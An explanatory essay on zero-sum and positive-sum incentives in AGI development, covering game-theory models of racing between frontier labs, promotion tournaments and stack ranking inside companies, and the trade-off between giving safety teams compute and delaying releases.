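# Zero-sum and positive-sum conditions in AGI development: incentives for safety and cooperation

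## What makes a contest zero-sum or positive-sum?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and they compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing power. A contest between them is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the others lose, and positive-sum if some choices would leave all sides better off. In a zero-sum contest, a company has no reason to make agreements with a rival, because whatever helps the rival hurts the company by the same amount. In a positive-sum contest, rivals can all gain from testing their models for longer or sharing what they have learned about making them safe, though they may not do so.

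The main competitors are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), puts four American companies at the top: Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, is led by Demis Hassabis; and Elon Musk's xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, covers these four and Meta, Europe's Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

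Much of what a lab's technical staff do is either capability work or safety work. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to keep models from causing harm. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), safety work includes safeguards against misuse and tests of those safeguards, careful training, methods for looking inside a model, and a readiness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. But thorough testing and holding a model back both slow a lab down, so simple models of the contest often reduce a lab's whole policy to one choice between being careful and being fast.

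### Payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes a contest by its payoffs. A payoff is the number a side assigns to a possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. The description doesn't include whether the sides are friendly.

The same players with the same possible moves can be in a zero-sum game or a cooperative one, depending on the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are travelling on separate trains and must each decide, without communicating, whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they don't, the game is zero-sum. If both win by meeting, no matter where, their interests coincide completely. If both win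 by meeting but each would do better at a different station, they have a shared interest in meeting and a conflict over where. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game.

He also gave a test for telling pure conflict from mixed motives, which plots every outcome as a point on a graph, with one side's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes downward, so any change that benefits one side hurts the other. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of outcomes that the two sides rank in opposite order and at least one pair that they rank the same way.

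Adding up the payoffs is quicker but requires more assumptions. Both sides' payoffs must be in a common unit, such as dollars, and gains and losses must be measured from a starting point. If two labs each stand at 2 today, a change that moves both to 3 is positive-sum, and one that moves both to 1 is negative-sum. The same contest can allow both kinds of change, and the contest between labs probably does.

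### Two labs, two tables

Suppose labs A and B are each about to train a new model, and they choose at the same time whether to be "careful" or "fast". "Careful" means giving safety work the time it needs, and "fast" means cutting it short to get ahead. The payoffs cover everything a lab cares about, including revenue, reputation and the chance of a disaster. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

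| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 4 (total 4) |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 (total 4) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore gets one more point by being fast whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, for a total of 2, the lowest in the table.

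"Fast, fast" is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only combination of choices where neither lab can do better by changing its own choice alone. "Careful, careful" is not an equilibrium because either lab could move from 3 to 4 by switching to fast. The game is named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma requires only that the payoffs follow this order, from best to worst: going fast alone, both being careful, both going fast, and being careful alone.

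Now change two of the numbers.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 (total 8) | 0, 3 (total 3) |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 (total 3) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

Here a lab that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both were careful. This could happen if a hasty win carried a serious risk of an accident that ruined the winner too. The name comes from a fable of Rousseau's in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2004), allows for a hare hunter who does better when the other hunter is after the stag, because he has the hares to himself. The same is true in the table, where a lone fast lab gets 3 and two fast labs get 1 each.

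The stag hunt has two equilibria. If B is careful, A does best by being careful (4 against 3), and if B is fast, A does best by going fast (1 against 0). A's best choice therefore depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, while going fast gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Being careful is better only when *p* is above one half. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so *p* must be above three quarters.

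Cooperation is harder with more players. Suppose a lab has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the result by going fast, and it thinks each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With the payoffs in the table, the lab would do better on average by going fast.

Both games are positive-sum. If both labs switch from moving fast to being careful, their total payoff rises from 2 to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 8 in the stag hunt, and each lab gains. But "fast, fast" is an equilibrium in both games, so the labs can end up there even though each would be better off if both were careful.

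In the stag hunt, good evidence that B will be careful is enough to make A careful. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because A does best by going fast against a careful rival, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 points for going fast would lower A's payoff from 4 to 2 against a careful rival and from 1 to −1 against a fast one, making careful the better choice whatever the rival does. Playing the game repeatedly can also help, because a lab can then respond to a rival's haste in later rounds.

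Some payoffs produce no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players do better if both develop unsafely than if both develop safely, unless unsafe play can build up a risk of disaster above roughly 13 per cent. Above that level, they do better if both develop safely, although unsafe development is still the tempting choice in every round.

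### A contest with a fixed total

First place on a ranking is different, because only one lab can hold it. If the top lab gets 1 and the other gets 0, the total is 1 in every cell, whatever the two labs do. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks companies this way, so no company can move up without pushing another down. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index also includes grades, which a panel of experts awards against absolute standards, so every grade can rise or fall at once. Of the eight companies that also had a grade in the previous edition, four went down and only one went up.

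A contest for a fixed prize can be negative-sum once we count what the competitors spend trying to win it. If two labs each spend 0.4 competing for a first place worth 1, their combined net gain is 0.2. If neither had spent anything, one of them would still have come first, and their combined gain would have been 1.

Whether a contest is zero-sum also depends on what the labs want. If each lab in the earlier prisoner's dilemma cares only about its lead over the other, both get 0 when they are both careful or both fast, while a lab that goes fast alone gets 4 and its rival gets −4. Every cell then adds up to zero, so the labs no longer have a shared reason to be careful, although nothing in the outside world has changed. Schelling warned against thinking of conflict like this. He took winning to mean gaining by one's own values, which may have little to do with beating the adversary. Unlike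 a lab that wants only to be first, a lab that wants revenue, new medicines and no catastrophe can gain a good deal alongside a rival.

### Colleagues, teams and companies

So far we have treated "the lab" as a single player with one set of preferences. Real labs contain thousands of people, and competition occurs between colleagues on a team, between teams in a company, and between companies. Each level has its own players and payoffs, so we have to ask separately whether the contest at each level is zero-sum or positive-sum.

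A contest can be zero-sum between teams but purely cooperative within them. Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three people played a zero-sum game against each other. Teammates had identical interests, so their only problem with each other was coordination. They sat apart and could talk only by telephone, and all six telephones were on one line, so the opposing team heard every word.

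The reverse can happen too. If two labs in the stag hunt have good reason to trust each other, being careful is the best policy for both. But inside one of them, ten engineers might be competing for two promotions that go to those who ship the most. The company's payoff is 4 for being careful and 3 for going fast, but an engineer who wants a promotion may do better by going fast. The company could then end up going fast without anyone at the top having chosen it.

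The relation between teams in the same company is partly zero-sum and partly positive-sum. Two teams that divide a fixed stock of computing power for the next three months are in a zero-sum contest over it, since every hour one team uses is an hour the other lacks. If their members also own shares in the company, they gain from each other's successes, so their relation as a whole is mixed-motive.

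### What the labs believe

The payoffs in the tables above are invented. Nobody has measured the labs' real payoffs, which depend on things like the chance of a disaster and the value of being first. There is better evidence about what people in the labs believe the payoffs are, and they act on those beliefs.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman called pacing "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without losing them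 commercial advantage. Martin points to a pressure against slowing down, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for restraint.

The labs may be in a stag hunt rather than the "classic prisoner's dilemma" that Axios described, although Martin thinks the companies see their position in much the same way as Axios. The statements support the claims that slowing together is better than racing together and that slowing alone is the worst outcome, both of which are true in either game. The games differ in whether a lab would still go fast if it were sure that its rivals were being careful. According to Martin, neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds, if anything, more like a stag hunt, where labs would slow down if they had that assurance.

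Researchers disagree about this too, though mostly with states rather than companies in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument for racing that treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that racing isn't in a racer's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, see the race between states as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Classifying by activity in this way seems the most promising approach for the labs, because the same two companies may well be in a prisoner's dilemma over release dates and a stag hunt over testing standards.

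Public statements can't settle the question, since a lab that meant to race regardless would still have good reason to say it would slow down if others did. According to the Future of Life Institute, the possible pause that labs have called for would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped simultaneously on verifiable terms, and no company has committed to going first.

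Mistaken beliefs alone can lead labs to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab can decide to go fast by looking only at its own payoffs, but in the stag hunt it also has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose the stag hunt table is the true one, but each lab thinks the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to go fast, so it goes fast too and gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. Each then sees its rival racing and takes this as proof that it was right. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a relevant reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He said the statement helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which means that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

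A lab can also misjudge its own payoffs. Suppose the 3 points for going fast alone are 5 points of profit and prestige minus 2 for the risk of a disaster. A lab that overlooks the risk expects 5 points, more than the 4 it would get if both labs were careful, so it goes fast even when it is certain that its rival will not.

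## How do AGI teams' incentives differ from ordinary software work?

People inside a lab compete for pay, promotion and influence, and this competition can be zero-sum even when the company would gain a lot from their cooperation. Software companies had this problem long before anyone was trying to build AGI, and economists and sociologists have studied it for decades.

### Promotion tournaments

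In many companies, colleagues compete for a fixed number of bonuses or senior jobs, and managers decide who gets them by ranking people against one another. Economists call this a promotion tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled one with two workers. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the employer can't tell the two apart. Whoever produces more gets a prize W₁, and the other gets a smaller prize W₂. If the workers are evenly matched, each adds effort up to the point where

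cost of a little more effort = (W₁ − W₂) × *k*

where *k* is how much that little more effort raises the chance of winning. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes. It also depends on luck, because *k* is smaller when luck plays a larger part in the result.

Suppose an extra hour of work each week raises a worker's chance of promotion by one percentage point. That extra hour is worth $500 to her if the promotion is worth $50,000, and $1,000 if it is worth $100,000. Lazear and Rosen used this reasoning to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president. The prospect of that salary gave him and his rivals a reason to work hard for years, even though his skills did not triple with his pay. Promotion contests like this, called tournaments, are also simple to run, since it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person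 produced.

The two workers in this model can win only by producing more. In a real office, they could also improve their chances by refusing to help each other. If an hour spent helping a rival lowers a worker's own chance of promotion by one percentage point, that hour costs her $500 in expected pay with the smaller prize and $1,000 with the larger one. A wider gap therefore increases the reward for both effort and withholding help. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) concludes that companies that base pay on relative performance should somewhat narrow the pay gaps among the workers they compare.

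Suppose a company ranks ten engineers and pays bonuses of $60,000 each to the top two, $20,000 each to the next six and nothing to the last two. The bonuses total $240,000 however well the engineers work. The engineer in third place has a free day. If she spends it on her own project, her chance of finishing in the top two rises by 2 points, which is worth $800. If she spends it fixing a fault that is holding up the engineer in second place, she saves him five days of work, but her own chance falls by 3 points, which costs her $1,200. Helping him therefore leaves her $2,000 worse off than working on her own project, although the company gains five days of work instead of one.

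If all ten engineers helped one another, the product would be better but the average bonus would still be $24,000. The contest for bonuses is therefore zero-sum, even though the work is positive-sum. An engineer could help someone on a separately ranked team without hurting her own bonus, so her incentive to cooperate depends heavily on whom the company compares her with. Work that prevents failures also ranks poorly under this system. An engineer who spends a week checking a colleague's code for a rare fault has little to show for it, because success means that no failure occurs.

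### Does competition really reduce help?

Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, made the trade-off precise. In the simplest version of their model, where helping doesn't make a worker's own tasks any harder, the amount of help that suits her best is

*h* = *e* − (1 − *c*)*p*

The prize for promotion is *p*, and *e* is her share of the company's total output, through profit-sharing or company stock. How well her manager can credit help to the person who gave it is *c*. When *c* is 0, all the credit goes to the colleague she helped. When it is 1, they share the credit equally, so helping doesn't affect which of them is ahead. Above 1, she gets most of the credit, and a bigger prize makes her help more.

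Drago and Garvey tested the model with a survey of Australian workers, most of them in manufacturing, which asked whether colleagues refused to lend their tools. In groups whose members had been in their jobs longest, roughly doubling the expected prize, from about $30 to $63 a week, lowered the estimated chance that colleagues "never" refused from 52 per cent to 47 per cent. The published version of the study, Drago and Garvey (1998), reports that profit-sharing appeared to have little effect. Lending tools is a modest kind of help, and a survey can't show that the prizes caused the refusals.

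Experiments are better evidence of cause. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) found that effort and sabotage in a laboratory tournament were both higher when the pay gap was wider. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) reports a field experiment with professional vegetable packers in India, which varied the gap between the winner's pay and everyone else's while keeping the total prize money the same. When an impartial expert judged the work, a wider gap led the workers to pack more, but less carefully. Nearly all preferred the wider gap when they had a choice.

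When the packers judged one another, they misreported their rivals' quantities and marked down their quality, and they did this more as the pay gap widened. This offset the gain in output. Most of them now chose the more equal pay scheme, even in a version where the less equal one offered more money in total. They didn't seem to mind competition itself, as long as their rivals weren't judging their work. The loss of quality under pressure is relevant to any team that has to choose between testing and speed, though vegetable packing is very different from training AI models.

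### Stack ranking and moral mazes

David Auerbach, a programmer and then a development lead at Microsoft from 1998 to 2003, described the company's tournament in Slate's *Tales of an Ex–Microsoft Manager* (2013). Once or twice a year, seven or eight managers met to rank all their programmers from best to worst, a practice known as stack ranking. They wrote each name on an index card, sorted the cards into four groups and then compared people in pairs within each group. Their boss took the result to a similar meeting one level up.

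Auerbach had three programmers, whom he considered good, great and fantastic. He wanted to grade two above average and one average, but his boss refused because another manager would have had to give up a high grade. Auerbach could either grade one above average, one average and one below average, or grade all three average. He chose the first and had to tell a good programmer that he was below average. Auerbach called the system a zero-sum game. He thought it encouraged people to undermine their colleagues and to join weak teams where they would stand out.

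Microsoft dropped the system in November 2013. In an email published by GeekWire, Lisa Brummel, the head of human resources, told staff there would be no more ratings and no more curve. Managers would now consider what people contributed to others' success as well as their own work, which in Drago and Garvey's model means a higher *c*. Each manager still had a fixed budget, so a large raise for one person left less for the others.

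People who knew Microsoft disagreed about how much harm its stack ranking had done. In *I have a different view on stack ranking* (2013), on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, a former employee who had started there in 1988 disputed the claim that everyone was miserable under it. Hacking Distributed's *Stack Ranking is Not the Cause of Microsoft's Troubles* (2013) lists markets that the company missed, such as virtualisation, which lets one computer do the work of several. This is only a partial defence of the ranking, because a company can miss a market when its teams don't work together. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, denied that ranking devalues teamwork. According to SHRM's *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate*, he said that a company gets teamwork if it evaluates and rewards it. He may be right, but only if managers can see who helped whom.

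Companies sometimes can't tell who did the work. *Moral Mazes* (Jackall, 2009; first published 1988), a study of American corporate managers, describes companies where success depended on luck, self-promotion and powerful patrons. One manager told Jackall, "What is right in the corporation is what the guy above you wants." People now use the book's title for any large organisation where managers advance by pleasing their superiors and avoiding blame.

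The sociologist Jackall studied a chemical company, a textile firm and a public relations firm. He said in an interview with Laroche (2006) that big corporations had no system for tracking credit or blame, and that both went to whoever happened to be nearby when something turned out well or badly. Bosses wanted immediate results, so managers thought in the short term. When a manager rose to the top, he usually filled the senior jobs with people who had risen with him. Successful managers also moved often, and according to *Moral Mazes* they could "outrun their mistakes".

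A moral maze is probably worse for safety than an ordinary tournament. In a tournament, the engineer in third place at least gains by doing good work of her own. A manager in a maze gains little by finding a problem that will appear only after he has moved on, and he may suffer for reporting it. In one of Jackall's cases, a manager called Brady took evidence of wrongdoing to the company's chief lawyer, who refused to deal with it, and the company fired Brady. Other managers thought his mistake was going around his boss.

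### One model instead of many products

The most basic reason an AGI team's incentives might differ is technical. A software company can sell many products, and one team's product can succeed while another's fails. Most of a frontier lab's products depend on the same few models, so an engineer who improves the training of the main model improves almost everything her colleagues sell. Withholding help therefore harms the lab more than it would harm an ordinary software company. But the person who withholds it may lose no more than they would at an ordinary company, so their own incentive to help may be no stronger.

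In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that large teams tend towards politics and protecting their territory. Lambert worked on the open model Tülu 3, and he draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. A project can fail if teams force their way into the company's most important work, or if managers try to include something from everyone in the final model. He expects the whole system to collapse if senior directors insist on having their own results in a model before they allow its release.

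Suppose team X has a new mixture of training data that raises the model's test score by 3 points, and team Y has one that raises it by 2. The two interfere with each other, so using both raises the score by only 2. The lab should use X's data alone. But if the director of team Y needs a visible contribution to win a promotion, he will push for both, even though the model would score a point lower.

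Places on the main training run are scarce. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, happens in only a few large runs a year, and teams have to fit their improvements into those runs. Lambert thinks it is impossible to expand the small group who make the final decisions about data and design. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, can take in improvements more continuously. Compute, the processing capacity that every experiment needs, was the main limit on the training projects he knew. Colleagues working on a shared model therefore have a common goal but compete for the few places on its training run.

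The common goal might also be temporary. A reader of Lambert's article suggested that labs could one day train parts of a model separately and combine them. Teams could then work in parallel without agreeing on everything, and success would depend less on the lab's structure. Each team would also have less reason to care how the other parts turned out.

Teams further from the main training run can work under looser conditions. Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes a year at the company in which he helped launch its coding agent, Codex. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI decided to launch one. Small groups usually started such projects without asking permission, and others joined when the work looked promising. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT to meet its launch date, it asked their managers and had two engineers the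 next day.

In a company with a fixed ranking, a manager who lends two good engineers weakens his own position. At OpenAI, the ChatGPT managers apparently didn't see it that way. French-Owen's account is firsthand, but it comes from one person in one part of the company, who enjoyed the job and said he might go back. He also describes less cooperative behavior. Researchers strongly tended to work on their own ideas, and a problem that seemed boring or already solved probably wouldn't get attention. That could hinder safety work, some of which consists of repeating tests on problems that everyone thinks they understand.

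### Growth, shares and outside offers

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when French-Owen joined in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later. Growth like this changes a promotion tournament because it adds senior jobs. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people where one in ten is a manager, 900 people compete for five openings a year if the company stays the same size and 5 per cent of its managers leave. If it grows to 3,000 in a year with the same proportion of managers, it needs 200 more managers. An ordinary employee's chance of promotion that year rises from about one in 180 to better than one in five, assuming the company promotes only people who were there at the start.

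Colleagues can then help one another without much harm to their own prospects, and a colleague's successful product may even create the next vacancy. French-Owen says OpenAI had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at office politics mattered less than it might elsewhere. He adds in a footnote that this might be changing because the company was hiring many senior leaders from outside, which he approved of. But if outsiders took half of the 200 new jobs in the example, existing staff would have half the chance of promotion and more reason to compete.

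Frontier labs also pay their staff partly in company shares or similar stakes. In Drago and Garvey's model, this raises *e*, the employee's share of the total, which encourages employees to help each other. But one employee's share of a large company is tiny. Suppose an engineer owns 0.01 per cent of a lab and can help a colleague in a way that makes the company worth $1 million more. Her stake gains $100. If helping also lowers her chance of a $50,000 promotion by one percentage point, she loses $500 in expected value. She would come out ahead only if her help added more than $5 million to the company's value.

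A major improvement to a lab's main model could easily be worth more than that. Equity is therefore most likely to encourage cooperation on the largest projects, and it probably does little for everyday favours. It also gives colleagues a shared interest in whatever raises the share price, which could be careful testing if investors expect a safety failure to ruin the company, or haste if they mainly reward the first lab to launch. Shares can make competition within a company less zero-sum while making its staff keener to beat other labs.

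Strong outside offers have mixed effects as well. An engineer who can easily find another good job doesn't need to win the tournament at this one, and her employer has to pay her roughly what others would, whatever her rank. But outside employers see little of the help she gave her colleagues. They are more likely to know about a major result with her name on it, so she has a reason to look better than her teammates even if her company never ranks anyone. Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge who did what. French-Owen couldn't tell people outside OpenAI in detail what he was working on.

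### Belief in the mission

Many people who join AGI labs believe AGI will be among the most important inventions in history, and some believe it could be disastrous if built badly or by the wrong people. Someone who cares about the result for its own sake behaves as if her share of the payoff were much larger than it is. Unlike a shareholding, this stake doesn't shrink as the company hires more people. An employee who wants a disease cured wants it just as much in a company of 3,000 as in a company of 100.

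The first-hand accounts suggest that the belief is real. French-Owen wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. An Anthropic employee who left in 2026 because of burnout praised the company's dedication to its mission in *Saying Goodbye*, written under the name mellogood. The employee had joined two years earlier, before 86.5 per cent of the current full-time staff.

A company growing that fast has to pass its beliefs on to many new people. French-Owen noticed that goals at OpenAI differed greatly depending on how long people had worked there, and that the longest-serving were the most likely to see the company as a research lab or a non-profit. So growth makes promotion less of a contest, but it can also weaken the mission. Anthropic's leaders evidently think its culture needs a lot of maintenance. Amodei told an interviewer that he spends about 40 per cent of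 his time on it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*).

A shared mission doesn't remove the desire for credit, either. Two researchers who both want AGI to go well may each be convinced that their own method should get the compute. They may fight harder than two people who only want a bonus, because each thinks a great deal depends on winning. People who share a mission can also disagree about whether it requires speeding up or slowing down.

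### Will a moral maze deploy AGI?

Alex Ray, an AI researcher, has argued that nearly every company of more than trivial size becomes a moral maze, and that a company claiming to be an exception has a lot to prove. If so, a moral maze will decide when and how to deploy AGI, and only safety plans that work inside one have much chance. Ray concluded that some plans will almost certainly fail, such as one that relies on everyone in the company thoroughly understanding the risks.

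One reply is that a founder who still controls the company doesn't have to please anyone above him, so his own beliefs may predict the company's actions better than its internal politics do. For example, Mark Zuckerberg turned Facebook towards the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds, which a company governed by internal politics would probably never have done. This matters for AGI because Altman, Amodei and Musk each helped to found the company they run. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, but he now works inside Google, which its founders no longer run.

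Ray accepted much of this reply but thought that a founder-led company could still be a maze for the ordinary employee. That seems right to me for any company with thousands of staff, and it limits what a founder can do in two ways. First, even a founder's bold decisions rely on information passed up through the company, and people who fear blame may have removed the bad news. Second, if AGI arrives through many small releases, none of which looks momentous, middle managers will make many of the decisions that matter. This is a serious concern because labs do release new models frequently and in small steps.

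French-Owen's account provides some contrary evidence. He found that OpenAI's leaders were very visible and regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging system the company used for nearly everything, which lets them hear from staff directly. He also saw ideas rise from below, especially in research, where the company at first had no plan for the next quarter. But Jackall told Laroche he suspected that personal ties might matter even more in decentralised organisations than in large hierarchies. He hadn't studied decentralised organisations in depth, and was drawing on conversations with people who worked in them. Where there are few formal rules about who gets resources, it helps to know the right people.

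### The work or the growth?

The cooperation that French-Owen saw might come from the nature of AI research or from working at a company that had tripled in size. The history of other technology companies suggests that growth accounts for a lot of it. In *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, Steve Yegge (2026) says that Anthropic is in a "Golden Age", a period of a few years in which a company innovates quickly and attracts the best people. He saw the same thing at Amazon, which he left in 2005, and at Google until 2011, after which he says Google split into silos that could hardly work together. French-Owen similarly thought that OpenAI resembled early Meta. Amazon, Google and Meta were building an online shop, a search engine and a social network at the time, not AGI.

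Yegge argues that golden ages last while there is more work than people. Once there are more people than work, they compete for territory. rlsutter, in *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, finds this a clean explanation of Google's decline but objects that having more work than people is not a steady state. It produces burnout as well as output, and an outside observer like Yegge can't tell the difference until people begin to leave. The farewell note from Anthropic fits this worry, although one resignation doesn't establish a trend. The Codex launch was hard on people too. The team built the product in seven weeks, and French-Owen, who had a newborn at home, worked until eleven or midnight most nights.

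Growth doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Google built a frontier model after its golden age ended. Lambert thinks Google learned to cooperate on its Gemini models, though it took longer than the other leading labs and first went through reorganisations and muddled launches. A large, mature company can apparently do this when the work demands it. But the work isn't enough by itself, because Meta was trying to build the same kind of model with plenty of talent and money, and Lambert thought it was still searching for the right culture when he wrote. These are one well-informed outsider's impressions of two companies, so they are weak evidence.

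Team size may matter more than company size. Lambert found that the most successful labs kept their core modelling teams small even as they grew. The Codex team had about 17 people. In a group that small, everyone knows who stayed late to fix someone else's code, so *c* is high and helping can improve a person's standing. A company with thousands of staff could keep this advantage inside its small teams and still have mazes between them. Cooperation within a safety team, for instance, would be weak evidence that the people in charge of the main training run will listen to that team.

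AI is now changing how these teams work. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's engineers had less contact with their colleagues because they worked with AI agents instead. The engineer in third place may soon have less power to hold up her rival, who can ask an agent to fix the fault. But people who rarely work together also have fewer chances to build the trust that makes them help each other without expecting a reward. The agents also use compute, which everyone in the lab has to share.

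## Do safety and capability teams compete for the same resources?

Safety and capability teams draw on the same compute, so in any given week their competition for it is zero-sum. But an hour of compute may be worth more to one team than the other, and both teams care about other things, such as when the next model comes out. Leo Gao, who has worked on safety research at OpenAI, thinks this allows trades that benefit both teams.

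Gao accepts that safety work can't take much away from capability work at a lab, but he thinks capability researchers mainly protect serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another. A lab with enough chips can run a thousand small experiments at once, but it can't test a finished model until training ends, however many people it hires. Capability researchers therefore hate it when a safety review delays their release. They mind much less if safety researchers take 5 per cent of the compute, and less still if the lab pays for a separate safety team that doesn't interfere with their work.

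When asked whether OpenAI's safety teams had all the staff they needed and lacked only time, Gao replied that he was describing the limits on capability work. Safety research may well be short of people and chips, which is why 5 per cent of a lab's compute could help it so much.

### Five per cent of compute or two weeks

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two costs could be. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

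software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose a lab gives safety researchers 5 per cent of the compute it uses for research and development, while the labour of people and AI on capability research stays the same. If capability progress is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.45, it slows by about 2.3 per cent (0.95^0.45 ≈ 0.977).

Now suppose the lab keeps all its compute for capability work but tests each finished model for two weeks before release, and capability work stops during the tests. It needs twelve weeks to make the progress it used to make in ten, so its rate of progress falls by one sixth.

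| What capability work gives up | Progress lost | Weeks of progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| 5% of compute and 5% of staff | 5% | 2.6 |
| 20% of compute | 9.6% | 5.0 |
| Two weeks in each release cycle | 16.7% | 8.7 |

On these assumptions, the delay slows the lab's progress about seven times as much as losing the compute does. Stopping for two weeks in every cycle slows progress as much as giving up a third of the lab's compute would.

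This result depends heavily on assuming that capability work stops during testing. Many researchers could start on the next model while others test the finished one. If 86 per cent of the work continued during testing, the two measures would slow progress by about the same amount. But the lab would still release each model two weeks later, and a rival might launch first. An engineer whose promotion depends on the launch would feel that delay directly, while the loss of 5 per cent of the compute would be spread over everyone.

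The way labs use their compute makes it easier to transfer a small share to safety research. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to other research, so the lab could presumably have moved 5 per cent of the total to safety without taking compute from a final run. That 5 per cent would have been $250 million, more than the $216 million that Epoch AI reports for all of Z.ai's research and development compute.

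A large enough transfer of compute away from capability research slows a lab down, even if its release dates stay the same. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, and give two invented examples. Capability research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute when there is no effort to slow down, and 20 per cent when there is. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut that large would slow progress by about 42 per cent.

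### The case against Gao

Gao was replying to Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that a frontier lab's safety teams, internal policies, public promises and beliefs about being responsible influence what it does. But he expects the lab to bend or discard any of these that seriously conflicts with its power or its ability to advance capabilities.

This can happen without anyone lying, and Ruthenis believes that many employees are sincere, possibly including the leaders. A lab funds safety projects as long as they don't cut meaningfully into the budget for capability work, and a project that is cheap for the lab may be very large by outside standards. Employees see real money going to real research and conclude that the lab cares about safety. When the lab later does something reckless, most of them find a reason to see it as the responsible choice, and the rest leave or lose their jobs. Similarly,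 a lab can easily support regulation or a pause until an opportunity arises for one that would actually restrain it.

Ruthenis asked for examples of a lab making a serious sacrifice for safety. He could think of only one, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models, which had changed his mind a little. He wrote before OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and Anthropic delayed a training run that November, so there are now more cases to test his view against.

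Another critic rejected the idea of a trade, arguing that if safety teams never slow a release, the lab is spending a small part of its resources on publicity that protects its capability work. The critic added that safety teams had been dissolved after claiming enough resources to affect the schedule.

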